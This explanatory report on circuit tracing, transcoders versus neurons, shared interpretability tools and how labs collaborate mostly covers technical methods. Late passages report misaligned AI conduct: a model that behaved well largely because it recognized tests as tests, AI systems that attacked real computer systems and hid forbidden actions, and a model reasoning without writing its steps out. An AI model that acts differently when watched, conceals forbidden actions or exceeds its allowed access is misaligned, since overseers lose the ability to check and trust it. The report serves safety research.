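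Sparse kernels, which are routines that skip inactive features, also help because nearly all of a transcoder's features are inactive. EleutherAI's training code uses these kernels and sends only the active features between GPUs. EleutherAI designed the code for groups with few GPUs and measured its speed on four GPUs in one machine.

This puts CLTs for models of one or two billion parameters within reach of academic groups, but CLTs for larger models remain hard to obtain. Even Google DeepMind included CLTs in Gemma Scope 2 only for the models with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. Tracing the 27-billion-parameter model with Gemma Scope 2 requires per-layer transcoders.

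### The case for returning to neurons

The experiment on GPT-2 did not include neurons, which need no training at all. Several later studies make the case for using them.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* compares neurons with sparse autoencoder features on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Given "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". The researchers ranked the units by their influence on this choice, using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence types. To test the ranking on 40 new pairs, they set all but the top-ranked units to their average values and checked whether the model still preferred the right verb. They then set only the top-ranked units to their averages, to see whether the preference disappeared.

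About 200 neurons were enough for a nearly perfect result on both tests, which was as good as the sparse autoencoder features. Two changes from earlier work made the difference:

- Earlier comparisons used the numbers in an MLP layer's output, where the layer has already mixed its neurons together. Using the neurons themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller.
- A newer way of estimating influence, which treats the nonlinear steps as fixed much as circuit tracing does, closed the remaining gap. It also needed one backward pass instead of ten.

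The paper repeats the comparison on two Gemma 2 models, using the older method of estimating influence, and again finds that neurons come close to sparse autoencoder features. However, the numerical test covers only one simple kind of grammar.

The same paper also repeats Anthropic's work on state capitals. For the Dallas question, tracing picked out 257 neurons, from which the researchers chose 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Anthropic had found with a CLT, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Steering five of the six changed the model's top answer. On most of 50 such questions, changing the strength of a single "say a capital" neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state.

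In November 2026, three of the Landscape report's co-authors argued for using neurons. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a Goodfire study, examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the experts raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote descriptions of individual neurons. Using only a description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though this is a fairly easy test. In a harder test, the researchers switched off a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could undo.

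The study accompanies Cammarata's October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which makes a broader claim. From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says the figures depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job.

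In a LessWrong reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) questions how far the sparsity result extends. The reply reports how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 per token, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The model Goodfire tested also has a shared expert that processes every token, which the test left untouched. With the shared expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, not 8%.

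These numbers are far above a transcoder's L0, which is usually in the hundreds, but the two are not directly comparable. A 2.9% rise in loss is a strict standard, whereas Anthropic's largest CLT for its 18-layer model failed to match the original on half the test prompts. The numbers also include every neuron a model needs on a token, and far fewer can matter for one answer, as in the grammar test, where about 200 did. The reply does show that neurons are not sparse enough for anyone to read everything a large model does at once.

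Anthropic has published similar work from its Fellows program. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct adds "John" on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on another about who wrote the fourth Gospel. This neuron seems to have two unrelated meanings when judged by the texts that activate it, but its output is the same in both. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

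The companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), tests practical uses. Selected neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Steering models with selected neurons worked about as well as trained methods.

None of these studies compares neurons and CLTs on the same numerical test. The grammar experiment uses sparse autoencoders, and the paper reporting it compares neurons with CLTs only by checking that the two produce similar groups for the same questions. It also notes that Anthropic's original paper compared CLTs only with neurons selected by how active they were, not with neurons traced by the full method. Goodfire used random directions as a baseline, and the Anthropic pieces compare neurons with search methods and trained classifiers.

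Replacement scores for unpruned graphs cannot show whether neurons or a CLT work better, because neurons automatically score 1.0. Scores for pruned graphs would be a fairer test, because deleted units count as error. Researchers could trace the same prompts in one model with neurons and with a CLT, prune both graphs to the same number of nodes, and compare the scores. They would still need steering tests to find out which graph better predicts what the model does.

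## Shared tools and the case for open collaboration

By August 2025, the organizations behind the Landscape report had released code for tracing circuits and training transcoders, several trained transcoders, and a website for reading the results. Researchers who want to compare neurons and CLTs on the same prompts can start from these tools. The releases are also the main evidence for the view that interpretability groups should collaborate openly.

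### What each group contributed

| Resource | Who made it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| circuit-tracer | Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, Anthropic Fellows | Makes attribution graphs and steers features |
| Attribute | EleutherAI | Makes attribution graphs, using separate code |
| clt-training | EleutherAI | Trains CLTs on a small number of GPUs |
| Gemma Scope transcoders | Google DeepMind | Supply the PLTs for tracing Gemma-2-2B |
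| CLTs for Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B | The joint project | Save users the cost of training their own |
| Neuronpedia | Decode | Makes, displays and stores graphs |
| *Attribution Graphs for Dummies* | Researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Goodfire | Teaches the method in two videos |

Hanna and Piotrowski wrote circuit-tracer in Anthropic's Fellows program, with Ameisen and Lindsey as mentors. The first version, from May 2025, worked only with PLTs. The August version added support for CLTs and used less memory. Goodfire wrote its own code for CLT graphs and used it internally for the greater-than study.

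Neuronpedia made its code public about two months before Anthropic's release. Lin (2025), in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, explains that every collaboration depended on the site's few engineers, which limited how many projects it could take on. With the code public, researchers can write the technical parts of a project themselves, and Neuronpedia's staff can fill in the interface. The team put most major new features on hold for two months to prepare the code for release.

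Visitors to the site can type a prompt, receive a graph within seconds, group its features into supernodes and share the result as a link. From August 2025 they could also steer features from the graph page. Lin had just added Qwen3-4B, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, and hoped people would compare this reasoning with the model's internal steps. But the site accepted at most 64 tokens for this model, far fewer than such reasoning usually takes, and did not yet let visitors steer it.

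Neuronpedia also accepts graphs that people make with other code or other models. To support this, Lin (2025, *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*) adapted a common file format from Anthropic's. Users can check a file for errors and missing fields with a validation tool before they upload it. By June 2025, Goodfire had uploaded a graph of GPT-2 Small, and EleutherAI had uploaded one of a small research model. Readers can examine both in the same interface, but the shared format does not make their contents comparable, since two graphs may still come from transcoders of different quality or use different pruning thresholds.

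The site also supplies shared feature labels written by a language model. Older labeling methods relied mainly on the words that activate a feature. They labeled one Gemma-2-2B feature "citation numbers", although in the examples the token after its strongest activation was always "8". Lin's newer method also gives the labeling model those next tokens, and it produced the label "say 8". Lin warns that the method may miss subtler patterns that span longer texts. The new labels became the default for the last ten layers of Gemma-2-2B, so a mistake in one label can mislead everyone who reads a graph containing that feature.

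### The argument for working together

Lin argued in the 6 August 2025 post announcing the report that laboratories should collaborate instead of competing to publish first. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues present the results of joint work in the report but do not make this argument. In May, Anthropic had given its own reasons for sharing tools.

Anthropic started from its chief executive Dario Amodei's point that people's understanding of how AI works lags far behind what AI can do. Free tools would let more people study language models, and some of those people might improve the tools. Anthropic also published graphs that its researchers had not yet analyzed and invited others to look for circuits in them. A laboratory could accept these reasons for releasing code and still compete with others on everything else.

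Lin goes further and gives three reasons for working jointly:

- Each organization can contribute what it does best.
- The organizations can check and review one another's work efficiently.
- They can avoid doing the same work twice.

Lin's main example is a comparison of transcoders, in which four teams divided the work of developing, training and testing eleven types on several models. Lin says this would have been burdensome and "surely slower" for a single team. Lin runs the platform that hosts such projects, and so has an interest in seeing more of them.

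### How well the reasons hold up

Four teams can train more transcoders than one, but nobody has compared four teams collaborating with four teams working separately. The Landscape report came out 19 weeks after Anthropic's March papers, and there is no similar project without collaboration to help judge whether that was fast.

The example better supports a benefit Lin does not mention, which is that collaboration makes designs easier to compare. The teams scored their GPT-2 designs on the same prompts with the same measure. If each team had published alone, with its own prompts and number of features, readers could not have told whether a higher score came from a better design.

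There is good evidence that the organizations have complementary strengths. The first public graphs of Gemma-2-2B combined Google DeepMind's transcoders, the Anthropic Fellows' tracing code and Decode's website. EleutherAI added experience in training with few GPUs.

The organizations duplicated some work. Attribute, circuit-tracer and Goodfire's internal code all do much the same job. EleutherAI and Google DeepMind both worked on sparse kernels, one for the PyTorch software framework and the other for JAX. Some of this duplication was unavoidable, since code for one framework does not run in the other.

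Publishing the engineering notes should at least save later groups some work. EleutherAI timed five ways of doing the same calculation, and the times ranged from 0.84 to 8.35 seconds. Google DeepMind found a mistake that slightly slows a JAX function for picking out the largest values.

Some duplication is also useful, because checking a result properly requires repeating part of the work. If all the groups had used circuit-tracer, a bug in it could have given them all the same false result. EleutherAI and Goodfire wrote their own code, so such a bug is unlikely to explain the findings they share with Anthropic.

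Their replications were not fully independent, however. Lin writes that Anthropic spent significant time helping other organizations understand the method and implement it correctly. This help probably prevented mistakes, but it also meant the other groups learned from the inventors what a correct result should look like. They also adopted the same assumptions, such as freezing attention. A replication by a group working only from the published papers would be a stronger test, and it would also show whether the papers describe the method well enough for others to use.

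Collaboration has another drawback, which Lin's post does not discuss. When several leading groups adopt one method, they have less time for alternatives, and if the method turns out to be a poor choice, they all lose that time. The return to neurons shows that the risk is real, since the joint comparison tested only types of transcoders. Lindsey and colleagues did list other approaches for future work, such as tracing an output back to the training data behind it or automating large numbers of probes.

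### Who used the tools

Visitors to Neuronpedia had made almost 5,000 graphs by 13 June 2025, about two weeks after the release, and over 7,000 by the time of the Landscape report in August. The rate fell from roughly 330 graphs a day in the first two weeks to about 40 a day after that, so curiosity probably accounted for much of the early use.

The totals also include every graph, whether or not anyone analyzed it. At two hours each, reading 7,000 graphs would take one person about seven years of full-time work, so most of them have probably never been read carefully.

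Later reuse is more informative because it took effort. *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, January 2026) announced that circuit-tracer could now handle any model in Transformers, a widely used software library for language models, if the user writes a simple mapping for that model. Tracing still requires transcoders trained on the model, so in practice far fewer models can be traced. The update allowed Neuronpedia to offer circuit tracing for Google's Gemma 3 models.

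By April 2026 people outside the five organizations were building on the tools, as Lin and colleagues describe:

- Researchers at Meta had trained TopK transcoders. One of them, Zheng Zhao, worked with Hanna to make circuit-tracer support them.
- Neuronpedia had added OpenMOSS's graphs, which include attention, for a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters.
- Michael Kenney, who works in the physical sciences and machine learning, had written circuit-motifs. This program searches attribution graphs for small recurring patterns of connections, a technique from systems biology.

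Kenney's program can load any graph in Neuronpedia's common format, whichever group made it, so Kenney did not need to train a transcoder or trace a model first.

This record shows that the software works for people who did not write it, and that some of them found it worth extending. The graphs could still be wrong, since a misleading method can also be popular. A discovery made with the tools and then confirmed by a method that does not use transcoders would be better evidence that the graphs are correct.

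AI may also be changing which parts of collaboration matter. Lin and colleagues write that, with the best current models, building a new interpretability tool often takes only a few dollars and a well-written prompt. But the results are hard to find. People often asked Lin and colleagues which extensions and replications of circuit tracing existed, so they launched Interpretability Explorer, a public directory that anyone can add to.

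The same post describes software by Zach Goldfine that helps coding agents repeat published studies. Goldfine used it to produce a draft replication of an Anthropic paper about emotion concepts, using six open models. If agents can write most of the code, dividing it among four teams saves less time than it did in 2025, and shared tests and people who check the results become more valuable.

### Whether the shared agenda lasted

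Two of the five organizations have since changed their priorities. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced its change on 1 December 2025, less than four months after the Landscape report. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write that the team has given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. It now picks problems that matter for the safety of future AI and measures progress on concrete tasks. Neel Nanda and Callum McDougall co-wrote both this post and the Landscape report.

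The team had found progress towards the older goal disappointing. It also thought most existing techniques struggled with the behavior that now matters most, which involves large models, long written reasoning and agents in complex environments. Nanda and colleagues call reverse-engineering models "one bet among several" and think an additional researcher would usually do more good elsewhere, but they do not ask others to stop.

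The team's account of sparse autoencoders is directly relevant to the transcoder comparison. The team spent much of 2024 on these tools and judged new designs by how accurately they reconstructed activations for a given number of active features. It now thinks it would have learned much more by testing whether sparse autoencoders helped with real tasks. It eventually concluded that they were useful for discovering unexpected things, but not useful enough to justify the effort the field was putting into them.

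The Landscape report's comparison has a similar weakness because it included no practical task. The joint project may have answered its question faster than separate teams would have, but it did not show that a better replacement score helps anyone understand a model. Nanda and Lindsey raised this problem in the report's section on future work and called for tests of understanding whose results others can verify. One idea was to give a model secret knowledge and see which methods uncover it.

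Nanda and colleagues illustrate the new approach with work by Lindsey's team at Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behavior in Anthropic's existing tests, largely because it recognized them as tests. Lindsey's team used steering to weaken this recognition, and the rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8%. The best steering direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not improve on it.

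Anthropic described its own change a year later, on 3 December, in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). According to the update, the team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. That program produced circuit tracing. Over the past year, the team had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards new ways of describing how models think.

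One reason is that a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable guide to what it is doing. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did these things, and Lindsey considers this a natural question for interpretability.

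Both teams have moved towards answering practical questions with the tools available, as the Landscape report recommended, rather than expecting a detailed account of a model's parts to come first. Attribution graphs were the most developed product of that earlier expectation. Neither team blames collaboration for the change.

Tool sharing has lasted longer. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, with transcoders for tracing circuits, in the same month it announced its new direction. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described another Anthropic Fellows project in *Circuits Updates*. Their J++ lens shows which concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers, but does not trace circuits. They released it in much the same way as circuit-tracer, with public code and a demonstration on Neuronpedia. But one company publishing its tools is a smaller commitment than five organizations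 dividing up a study.

### Two other kinds of joint work

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) brought together an even wider group to review the field's unsolved problems. Its contributors came from Apollo Research, Harvard, MIT and other institutions, including all five organizations behind the Landscape report. Joshua Batson, Lindsey, Tom McGrath and Nanda worked on both. A shared list of problems leaves each group free to choose its own methods, so it is less likely to concentrate effort on a single method. But it doesn't produce common software or repeat experiments.

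OpenAI began a very different arrangement in November 2026. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as outside assessors of its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine their own alignment or human control. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its staff will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests.

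The assessors get access to closed systems, which no open collaboration on small models can offer. In return, they accept OpenAI's rules on security, conflicts of interest and publication. Apollo Research secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Readers of the assessors' reports won't be able to rerun the work and dispute the results, as anyone with a suitable computer can do with a trace of Gemma-2-2B, even though the assessors are studying far more important models.
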